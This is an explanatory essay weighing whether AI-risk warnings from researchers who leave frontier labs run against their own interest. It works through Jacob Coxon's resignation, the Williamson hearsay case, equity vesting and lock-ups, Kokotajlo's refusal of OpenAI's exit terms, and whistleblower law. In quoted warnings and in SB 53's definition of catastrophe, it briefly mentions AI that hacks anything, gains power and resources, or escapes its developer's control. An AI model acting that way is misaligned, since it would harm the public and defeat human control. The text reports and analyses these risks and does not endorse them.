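# Do AI risk warnings by departing researchers run against their interest?

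## What does it mean for a warning to run against its author's interest?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and published a warning on the social platform X. He had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, for about three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, that could go on to improve itself. He said OpenAI staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they thought no rival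 would be as careful (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He wanted the companies to coordinate and thought that even a temporary pause on improving their models might be necessary (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

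Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. It reached far more people than the earlier ones, with over 150 million views in two days.

Critics say that AI companies talk up the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the firms already in the lead. In Axios' *Scoop*, an interview of 9 September, Coxon said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He had left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, though he still held stock in OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, found the warning vague and short of proof, but she wrote that losing the stock showed he was willing to give up money for his beliefs and "shields him" from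 the charge of profiting from Anthropic's stock-market listing.

A speaker who gains nothing by exaggerating has one less motive to mislead, so he deserves the same trust as a disinterested stranger. Someone who loses something by speaking seems to also give us a positive reason to think he means it. This stronger idea is the against-interest premise, the claim that a departing researcher's warning deserves extra belief because the researcher loses more than he gains by making it. Coxon's sentence to Axios, taken alone, is only a reason to rule out one motive to mislead.

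Testing the premise takes some terms from employment and economics. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Frontier labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options or similar rights in the company. A grant of equity vests when it becomes the employee's own after set periods of work. The first vesting date is called the cliff, and anyone who leaves before it keeps none of the grant. Even after shares vest, a lock-up can stop holders from selling them for a period, usually after a stock-market listing. Most lock-ups last 180 days and cover employees as well as investors, according to *Initial Public Offerings*, a guide from the SEC, the US market regulator. Opportunity cost is the value of the best option a person gives up. A costly signal is an act that shows something about a person because someone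 of whom it was not true would lose too much by doing it. For example, a long money-back guarantee signals quality because a seller of shoddy goods would go broke honouring it.

### The rule on statements against interest

American courts have a more detailed version of the same intuition. They generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The Supreme Court listed the hazards in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). The speaker might be lying, might have misperceived the events or might remember them badly, and listeners might misunderstand the words or take them out of context. Because the speaker is absent, nobody can cross-examine him to check for these problems.

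Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes a hearsay exception for statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. Under the current text, the statement must be one that a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made only if he believed it to be true, because of the harm it could do him. When he made it, it must have run strongly against his financial or property interests, seriously undermined his own legal claim against someone else, or exposed him to civil or criminal liability. If a party offers the statement in a criminal case as one that exposes the speaker to criminal liability, other circumstances must also clearly support its trustworthiness.

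Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court in *Williamson*, explained the reason for the rule: people, even those who are not especially honest, tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. This addresses only one of the risks of hearsay, that the speaker is lying. A man can sincerely confess to a crime and still misremember what happened. Similarly, a researcher can give up a fortune to warn that AI may kill everyone by 2030, and be sincere but wrong. That the warning ran against his interest is at most evidence that he believes it, and other evidence is needed to show that it is accurate.

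The case concerned a story that only partly damaged the person who told it. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris's rental car for weaving and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk. Harris admitted to a federal drug agent that he had been carrying the cocaine and said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. His first account also included an unidentified Cuban and a delivery to a dumpster, but he admitted inventing those parts when the agent began to arrange a controlled delivery. In his second account, he was still working for Williamson. Harris later refused to testify at Williamson's trial, and the judge let the agent repeat the whole account.

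The Supreme Court held that this was too generous. The exception covers only the individual remarks that damage the speaker, and a damaging remark does not make the remarks around it more credible. O'Connor wrote, "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Harris gave up his only possible defence when he admitted that he knew about the cocaine, but he lost little by naming Williamson and may have gained, because minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences than its leaders, especially if they help to catch the leaders. The Court sent the case back so that the lower court could examine the confession remark by remark.

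The justices disagreed about how much of a self-damaging narrative courts could admit. On Justice Anthony Kennedy's reading, as O'Connor described it, courts could admit a whole narrative that was self-damaging overall, minus its clearly self-serving parts. Justice Antonin Scalia joined O'Connor but cautioned that a remark does not stop being self-damaging merely because it names someone else. Context can also make an innocent-looking sentence damaging. O'Connor's example was "Sam and I went to Joe's house", which seriously damages the speaker if Sam and Joe turn out to be conspirators.

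A listener can judge Coxon's warning claim by claim in the same way. His claim that AI developers fear extinction hardly depends on his sacrifice for credibility, because two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic confirmed it at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads one of its oversight teams, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Coxon's accusation that neither company acts responsibly is closer to Harris naming Williamson, because it mostly blames others, although Coxon takes some of the blame himself, having done the work for three years. In a remark that attracted much less attention, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and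 that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. That remark favours Anthropic, and someone who only wanted to convince people of his accusation would have left it out. By the logic of *Williamson*, it perhaps deserves extra belief more than anything else he said.

The parallel has limits. Rule 804(b)(3) governs whether a court may hear a statement, which a newspaper reader doesn't have to decide. Coxon is also available for questioning, unlike Harris. And Harris was describing his own recent conduct, whereas an AI warning is mainly a forecast. It is still useful to ask, as in Harris's case, which remark harmed the speaker's interests, and compared with what.

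### Three checks on a claimed sacrifice

Under the federal rule, the damage has to exist at the moment of speaking. A resignation should therefore be judged by the payoff the person could expect that day, not by what happened later. When Coxon quit in September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The company listed in November at $1.5 trillion and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) observed that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. But when he resigned, Coxon faced several possible outcomes, including a listing near $2 trillion, a long delay, and a collapse in the price before he could sell.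 The size of his sacrifice is the average payoff across those outcomes, weighted by how likely each looked at the time.

Rewards, too, should be judged by what the person had reason to expect. Coxon became famous, but he told the news agency AFP in November that everything that had happened had surprised him. If so, an audience of 150 million cannot have been his motive. The prospect of a smaller audience could have been, since earlier resignations had made headlines and he could have known that, which gave him reason to expect some attention.

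A second mistake is to treat resigning and warning as a single decision. What a researcher loses by resigning, whether or not a warning follows, is separate from what the researcher then loses by warning in public instead of staying silent. Coxon's loss of Anthropic stock came entirely from leaving, since he would have lost just as much if he had resigned on 8 September and said nothing. By speaking, a researcher risks being sued by the former employer, for instance under a non-disparagement clause (a contract term that forbids criticism of the employer), and being turned down by other labs that don't want to hire a public critic. The risk also depends on what the researcher reveals. Ian Krietzberg, a correspondent at Puck News whom Forlini quoted, pointed out that Coxon had disclosed no non-public information about either company. That makes his warning less useful to a regulator, and probably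 also less risky for him.

Some people make only one of the two decisions, to leave or to speak. Hubinger and Marks spoke without leaving. So did the employees of frontier labs, more than 1,100 of them by Fortune's count, who signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Others presumably leave over safety and say nothing, so few people hear of them. Since the against-interest premise is a claim about warnings, what a person loses by speaking supports it directly. What they lose by leaving suggests that they badly wanted to go, but this backs up the warning only if the danger was the reason, as opposed to exhaustion, a quarrel with a manager or a better offer. Losing more by leaving can also mean losing less by speaking. Coxon said that he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit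 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He gave up more by doing so, but a man who does not plan to apply to another lab has less to fear from offending one.

The remaining check, from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Williamson*, is to compare the person's choice with the best realistic alternative. She thought that none of Harris's statements qualified as against his interest, even those that looked like plain confessions. The police had caught him with 19 kilograms of cocaine. He could have denied knowing about it, but that was unlikely to save him, so he gave up almost nothing by admitting his part.

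When a researcher changes jobs, the relevant figure is the gap between what the two jobs pay, but people who add up the losses often measure from zero. Some count the whole lost salary as a sacrifice, though someone with these skills will find other paid work. Others treat the new pay as pure profit and ignore the larger sum the researcher would probably have earned by staying. The gap is the right measure for Coxon, who said in November that he planned to work for a nonprofit, perhaps a safety organisation (the term these chapters use for a body, usually a nonprofit, that researches, evaluates or campaigns on the risks of AI).

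How much Coxon lost by resigning depends on what he would have done otherwise, which is hard to settle. Before he resigned, he had raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role inside Anthropic, according to Mint. He could also have waited two more months, until the first part of his grant vested, and then resigned and posted the same words. Compared with waiting, he lost that part of the grant and two months' pay, while compared with a full career at Anthropic, he lost the entire grant and years of salary. Both comparisons are valid, but the larger loss assumes he would have stayed that long.

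### Interests other than money

The federal rule covers money, property, legal claims and legal liability, but not shame or the loss of friends. New Jersey's rule also covers "social interest", according to a New Jersey Courts report on the state's rules. The broader list is a better guide for departing researchers, because much of what they lose and gain is not financial. Their reputation can rise with the public while it falls among former colleagues. They also care about their own conscience and the good opinion of the groups they belong to.

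The same decision can be a loss under one of these headings and a gain under another. Coxon said that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". If that is how he felt, resigning cost him stock but also brought him relief. Shortly before he left, he met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now works on AI safety, and Kokotajlo told him that quitting was the right decision. So he had approval in one circle as he gave up his place in another. Forlini's praise for his giving up the stock shows how a financial sacrifice can also add to a person's credibility, which is valuable to anyone who wants to influence policy or be invited to speak about it.

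In judging whether a warning runs against its author's interest, the rewards that matter are those that would also tempt someone who did not believe the warning. If peace of mind counted as well, every voluntary act would serve the interest of the person who does it, and nobody could ever speak against interest. Money and fame would tempt a person who did not believe the warning, but relief of conscience would not, because a researcher who privately thinks the danger is nonsense has no guilt to relieve. Such relief therefore doesn't make a warning less sincere when it accompanies a financial loss.

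The wish to belong is hard to classify. Like money, it can lead a person to repeat views he doesn't hold, in this case to win a group's approval. But it can also shape what he believes. A person whose friends all fear AI has some reason to come to fear it too. He might then give up a great deal of stock for a conviction that is sincere, but that he holds partly because his friends do.

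## How much pay and stock does a researcher give up by leaving?

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab mainly loses unvested stock, which a new employer may or may not make up for. How much they lose depends on how long they have worked at the lab and how much its share price has risen since the grant.

### What the labs pay

Official figures for individual researchers are scarce. US rules require listed companies, such as Meta and Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet, to publish what they pay their top executives and their median employee, but not what they pay researchers. OpenAI is still private and has to publish even less. Anthropic gave more detail in the prospectus for its November 2026 listing, but mostly about its staff as a whole.

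Salary seems to be the smaller part of a researcher's compensation. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each* cites a 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative business partner, a support role. It offered $140,000 to $190,000 a year and described equity as a major part of total compensation. A researcher presumably earns more, but even at double the top of that range, two months' salary would be about $63,000, and the stock is usually worth far more.

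Anthropic grants its staff restricted stock units, or RSUs, which become shares once certain conditions are met. On 30 June 2026 the company still had $23.7 billion of RSU costs to record over the coming years, according to its SEC filing, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. This average is a poor guide to any one researcher's stock, because it includes recruiters and lawyers, and because accountants value RSUs at the share price on the day of the grant, which was well below the listing price.

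Anthropic has not disclosed how it divided its stock among staff, so the figures for individuals are outside estimates. Eastern Eye relays two from a Reuters report. The private-market research firms Hill and Sacra suggested that 598 employees other than the founders could each hold at least $100 million. Sacra also estimated that around 2,800 current and former staff have at least $1 million in vested equity. Reuters could not verify either number. Many of the other employees have not been there long, as Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024.

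Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed one former OpenAI researcher, Andrew Ho, who left in July 2026 after eight months to start a company selling training data to AI labs. He said he had about $700,000 in vested shares. If they vested evenly over his time there, he earned about $1 million in stock a year, or $4.2 million over four years. That is close to the Anthropic average, but it may be a coincidence, because Ho was estimating the value of shares that were not yet publicly traded.

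### What happens to the stock on the way out

NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's RSUs vested only when two conditions were met. The employee had to complete a period of service, which for most awards was four years for the full grant. The company's registration statement, the document that allows it to sell shares to the public, also had to take effect. So before November 2026, even someone who had served long enough for part of a grant had not received the shares. Companies that set both conditions often let people who leave keep the units for which they have completed the service and wait for the listing, but this depends on the wording of the grant.

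Longer-serving staff also hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had $119 billion in paper gains, about $73 billion of it on options they could already exercise. The average exercise price was $2.91 a share. To turn an option into money, its holder may have to pay the exercise price and a tax bill, then find a buyer for the share.

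Researchers who leave normally keep their vested stock, although Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. They may not be able to sell it right away. Ho told Roytburg that he could not legally sell his shares until OpenAI had gone public and the lock-up had ended. He called them "this huge proportion of my net worth" and said he was stressed about what would happen to them. He thought it implausible that OpenAI's valuation would double after a listing but plausible that it would halve, which would cut the value of his shares from $700,000 to $350,000 before he could sell any.

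Ho still owns his $700,000 in shares and would have carried the same risk if he had stayed, so the shares are not part of what he gave up. By leaving, he lost his unvested stock and the pay he would have earned. His own reason for leaving was commercial. He told his former colleagues that the frontier labs were overvalued, which was bad for the price of his own shares. But part of his argument was that models are poor at judging which experiments matter, and his new company planned to sell data to fix that.

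A researcher can also leave with money from stock already sold. Private labs sometimes arrange a tender offer, in which the company or an investor buys shares from staff at a set price. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* described one in 2025, when Anthropic offered current and former staff with at least two years' service the chance to sell back up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. In April 2026 a second sale covered about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. People who sold shares in that sale keep the cash whether they stay, leave or speak out. They also received less than a third of the price at which Anthropic listed seven months later.

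Shares in the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta are publicly traded, so researchers there can sell their stock as it vests, except during the blackout periods when large technology companies typically bar staff from trading. If they resign, they lose their unvested stock but probably will not be stuck with vested shares they cannot sell, as Ho was.

### Coxon's two missing months

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and he told Axios that shares there begin to vest after six. The Standard, carrying an AFP report, wrote that he left before his shares had "fully vested", which could suggest that he kept some, but by his own account none had vested. The size of his grant is not public.

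Suppose his grant was worth $4 million, a round number near the two averages above, and vested evenly over four years with a six-month cliff. He would get none of the stock if he left before the end of the sixth month, when $500,000 would vest at once. The other $3.5 million would vest at about $83,000 a month over the next 42 months if he kept working there.

On these numbers, Coxon had worked four of the six months needed to receive his first instalment of stock, and by leaving he lost the share those months represented, about $333,000. Staying two more months would have brought him the full $500,000 on top of his salary. That is $250,000 for each extra month, three times the normal rate. Anyone thinking of resigning just before a vesting cliff has an unusually good financial reason to wait.

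Of the $4 million, $3.5 million was pay for 42 months of work that Coxon never did. How much of that $3.5 million he gives up depends on where he works during those months. He would lose little or none of it at a rival lab with similar pay, but most of it at a nonprofit, which has no stock to offer.

The $0.5 million is harder to dismiss, because he could have had it and still left the industry by the end of the year. He might have been unwilling to help build the models for another two months. But the loss also brought him publicity. The headline of the Axios interview was about the equity he had given up, and there would have been no such story if he had waited for the first instalment.

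The larger sum could still apply, because the safety role that Coxon had considered inside Anthropic would presumably have kept his grant vesting. If that was his real alternative, he turned down a job that came with the whole $4 million. The relevant figure is therefore about $0.5 million for explaining why he left when he did, and between $0.5 million and $4 million for estimating what he gave up by leaving the labs altogether, depending on what he earns over the rest of the four years. The grant is invented, so the true sums could be several times larger or smaller.

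The hypothetical also simplifies the vesting schedule. Anthropic's filing confirms the four years for most awards, but Coxon is the only source for the six-month cliff. A cliff that short is plausible, since Ho's OpenAI shares had vested within eight months. If the cliff had been a year, as is common elsewhere in the technology industry, Coxon would have had to stay eight more months to secure $1 million, and leaving when he did would look less remarkable.

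The RSUs also depended on a listing, so waiting was less certain to pay off than it looks in hindsight. Coxon would have completed the required six months of service in early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. In September he could not have known that the timing would work out. If the listing had slipped by a year, he might have worked the two remaining months, left, and then had to wait for access to his shares, assuming that his grant allowed leavers to keep them at all.

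### What the listing did to the forfeited shares

RSUs are promises of a set number of shares, so what Coxon forfeited kept changing in value after he left. Investors who bought into Anthropic in May 2026, around the time he joined, paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later stock split, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). Anthropic (2026) confirmed that it sold shares to the public at $83. They opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The following morning they fell more than 10 percent, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic*.

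At the May price, the hypothetical $4 million grant would have been about 67,900 Anthropic shares, and its value would have changed as follows.

| Price per share | First six months' stock | Remaining 42 months' stock | Whole grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (funding round, May 2026) | $0.50 million | $3.50 million | $4.00 million |
| $83.00 (offer price, 18 November) | $0.70 million | $4.93 million | $5.64 million |
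| $97.17 (first day's close, 19 November) | $0.82 million | $5.77 million | $6.60 million |

The share price used to set the size of the grant affects its value more than the first day of trading does. If Anthropic had instead used the April tender offer price of $25.91, the same $4 million would have bought about 154,000 shares. Those shares would have been worth $12.8 million at the IPO price, including $1.6 million for the first six months' stock. Such a rise also makes it harder for a new employer to compensate a researcher who leaves, because another $4 million grant at the new employer's current share price would replace the old grant's original value but none of its growth.

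The published valuations of Anthropic are a poor guide to these sums because they count different things. The first day's close has appeared as $1.3 trillion in The Standard and as roughly $1.75 trillion in CNA. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, explains how this can happen. In the amended prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the sale. Some reporters multiply the price by that number. Others add the options, RSUs and other securities that may one day become shares, which brings the count to about 18 billion on Freedom Bunker's figures. (Anthropic later enlarged the offering, so the narrower count rose slightly too.)

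At $83 a share, the two methods give about $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* gives both figures. The Standard's report used the wider count for the listing and apparently the narrower one for the close, so Anthropic's valuation appeared to fall from $1.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion even though its share price rose 17 percent that day. Coxon's former colleagues got richer, because only the price per share matters to someone holding or forfeiting a fixed number of shares.

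In September, Coxon could have expected a higher share price, because the talk then was of a valuation near $2 trillion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) noted that the price range Anthropic announced in November, $70 to $78, fell well short of that. At $2 trillion, each of the 18 billion shares would have been worth about $111, the hypothetical grant $7.5 million, and its first instalment $0.9 million. So if he believed the talk, he was giving up more than the offer price later implied, before any discount for the risks.

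He would also have had to wait for most of the money. Anthropic arranged to release shares in stages instead of on one lock-up date for everyone, according to the prospectus schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The same part of the schedule covers current and former employees, so resigning does not by itself free the shares. Eligible staff could sell 10 percent on the first trading day and another 35 percent after Anthropic published its 2026 results, International Business Times UK reported. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* tied the second release to the first quarterly results, but the prospectus ties it to the annual results.

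More releases follow in 2027. The largest, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter results or 180 days after the date of the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by about mid-May. This is consistent with an Associated Press report, carried by KSL, that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. After the first two releases, most staff must also use a trading plan, in which they set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic has extended that to 60 for many employees, according to Mint.

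Suppose Coxon had stayed until November and received the first instalment in the table, about 8,500 shares. If the general staff rule applied to him, he could have sold 850 of them on the first day, for about $82,000 before tax at the closing price. The rest would have stayed locked for months, while their price could change and other holders gained the right to sell. In the first 76 days alone, insiders could sell up to 1.6 billion shares, almost twice the 825 million that Anthropic first planned to offer. They may not sell that many, but the possibility is a reason to value locked shares at less than the quoted price.

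The founders must wait longer to transfer most of their shares, until the third-quarter results of 2027 or a year after the prospectus, though they may transfer up to 29 percent in the spring. Each of the seven also sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at $83, and so had cash from the listing before most of the staff did.

### Leaving with the stock already vested

The people who stand to lose the most money by leaving are often between newcomers like Coxon and veterans in tenure, partway through vesting a large grant whose price has multiplied. Of the $119 billion in option gains at Anthropic in September, about $46 billion had not yet vested. Someone who received low-priced options in 2024 and resigned before they had all vested could easily forfeit more than Coxon did, even under generous assumptions about his hypothetical grant, and still leave very rich.

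Half a million dollars also matters more to someone early in a career with few savings than to someone who has already sold $20 million of stock. Coxon was young, but he had his OpenAI shares to fall back on.

Plans to give the money away complicate this further. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of stock with shares of its own, KSL reported, so if a researcher forfeits a grant they meant to donate, the charity loses both the grant and the matching shares. The researcher might hardly notice the difference in their own finances, yet regard the lost donations as the most serious loss from leaving.

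Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 was at the other extreme from Coxon's. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, was 75 and said he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had been at Google for about ten years, long enough for a typical four-year grant to vest twice, and Google's stock was easy to sell. Axios wrote that the Google researchers who had resigned over safety before Coxon had also left after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested."

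Hinton may have had some recent stock grants that were still vesting, but at his age he mainly stood to lose a few more years of pay. That loss was probably small compared with what he had already earned, so his resignation from Google is weak evidence of sacrifice and gives listeners little reason to trust him more. This does not make him less sincere than Coxon, and he had decades more experience to draw on.

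## What legal risk does speaking out add?

A researcher who warns in public after resigning may face a lawsuit from the former employer or lose vested stock. The risk depends mainly on which contracts the researcher signed and whether the warning reveals anything from inside the company.

### What binds a former employee

New staff at a frontier lab normally sign a confidentiality agreement that still applies after they leave. Its terms can be broad. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to a departing employee included strategies, forecasts, staffing and "philosophies" among their examples of proprietary information, along with trade secrets and computer programs. A researcher can write that AI could kill everyone without breaching such terms, because anyone can form that opinion from public material, but may well breach them by writing that the company's internal forecast puts the danger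 in 2028.

Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe comes closer to a breach. Read literally, a ban on revealing forecasts and philosophies could cover his colleagues' fears of extinction. But lab employees had voiced such fears publicly for years, so little of this was still secret.

Trade-secret law applies even to someone who has signed nothing. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. This definition easily covers the design of an unreleased model, but not a prediction about superintelligence. The Act gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but that immunity doesn't extend to posting the secret on X.

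A general warning can breach a non-disparagement clause without revealing anything. OpenAI's 2024 version prohibited "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. A former employee bound by that clause could probably still have said that AI is dangerous, but saying that OpenAI was behaving recklessly, as Coxon in effect did, would have been much riskier. Truth is a defence to defamation, but a true statement can still be derogatory and so breach the clause.

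Companies usually put non-disparagement clauses in an exit agreement, which departing employees can normally refuse to sign if they give up some severance pay. OpenAI's agreement also included a release of legal claims against the company, including claims of retaliation for whistleblowing. Employees could still give information to government agencies, but waived any money they might receive for doing so.

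The same document sent disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. An arbitration clause does not prohibit warnings, but it affects what a dispute costs. At OpenAI, the two sides would split the arbitrator's fees, and the loser would generally pay the winner's lawyers. Even with a good case, an individual would face a serious financial risk in a dispute with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

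### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Under OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, criticizing the company could cost departing staff money. Staff then held equity as units that gave them a share of the company's profits. To keep their vested units, departing staff had to sign a release within 60 days, but the version OpenAI sent them expired if they didn't sign it within seven. Vox's Kelsey Piper saw this seven-day deadline in two cases, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

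Even after a former employee signed the agreement, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal fees if it could prove that he had broken the terms, for instance by disparaging the company. He also had to keep the terms secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former researcher was silent because he was content or because he had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI for two years, refused to sign. He wrote that the stock would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed that this total included the stock. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at about $2 million, so on his percentage the family had about $350,000 without it. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. The confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still barred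 him from revealing secrets.

Vox reported on OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so from people who refused to sign. He said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. CNBC reported that it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides. Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

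Kokotajlo accepted the risk of losing about $2 million in vested stock, but in the end he kept all of it. The risk is better evidence of his sincerity than the outcome, because he could not have known that OpenAI would back down within weeks. If he had thought there was only a 50% chance that the company would cancel his units, his expected loss would have been $1 million. He seems to have thought the chance was much higher, since he wrote about the equity as something he had already given up.

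Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is better evidence for the against-interest premise than Coxon's grant, which Coxon lost by leaving, not by speaking. Kokotajlo could have resigned, signed and kept the money, losing mainly the freedom to criticise. But he took the risk before he had a particular warning to give, so his refusal mostly shows that he thought he might one day have something important to say. It is weaker support for any specific forecast he made later.

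The old terms may not have been enforceable. A commenter in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex Employees* argued that general contract law does not normally let one side add surprising new terms without offering something in return. When they joined, employees had agreed to sign a general release, which most people would take to mean a waiver of legal claims, not a lifelong ban on criticism. The commenter had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ. Nobody seems to have tested the argument in court before OpenAI dropped the terms, and a departing employee with a week to decide and most of his savings at stake could not have relied on it.

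An employer has this kind of leverage only over people who hold its stock. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee reported that they were never under a non-disparagement agreement because they left OpenAI before the cliff and had no vested equity. Coxon was in the same position at Anthropic. He still held OpenAI stock, but he had left that company well after it promised to stop using vested equity in this way. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in July 2024 that Anthropic would not enforce old non-disparagement agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

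### Which warnings the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law aimed most directly at frontier labs. It bars them from retaliating against employees who report dangers and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not mention former employees. Coxon worked on pre-training, so the law probably would not have covered him even before he resigned.

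SB 53 protects only disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. The law does not protect a post on X warning about the end of the world, even if the employee sincerely believes it. An older California law protects a wider range of employees, but it too concerns reports of suspected violations to the authorities or inside the company.

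The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it remains a proposal. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, serious security vulnerabilities, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, the Attorney General, Congress or their own managers, but this list does not include public commentary either. Employers could not use contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into arbitration.

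The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further, covering former workers and, under certain conditions, people who go to the press or the public. Before going public, they generally have to report to the authorities and wait, usually for three months, for appropriate action. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. The directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

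The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Many warnings about AI describe irreversible damage, but building a dangerous technology is not in itself a breach. The directive also applies mainly to work-based relationships under European national laws, so a researcher in San Francisco would struggle to rely on it.

All three therefore help a researcher with a document more than a researcher with only a forecast. Someone who makes a general warning is protected mostly because it is hard to sue over an opinion. In California, a defendant can also ask a court to dismiss a weak lawsuit over speech on a public issue early, and can recover legal fees if the request succeeds. But that law was written for lawsuits and may not help someone whose contract sends the dispute to arbitration.

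### What companies have done to people who spoke

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had spoken publicly while working there. Mikita Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Jasmine Wang had signed the open letter asking the US government to help slow AI development. Tomek Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi collected these posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

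OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to write to this person on Signal, an encrypted chat app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. One of them, Korbak, said the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. The researchers said OpenAI never told them in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled.

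Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI replied that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, but did not say what the breach was.

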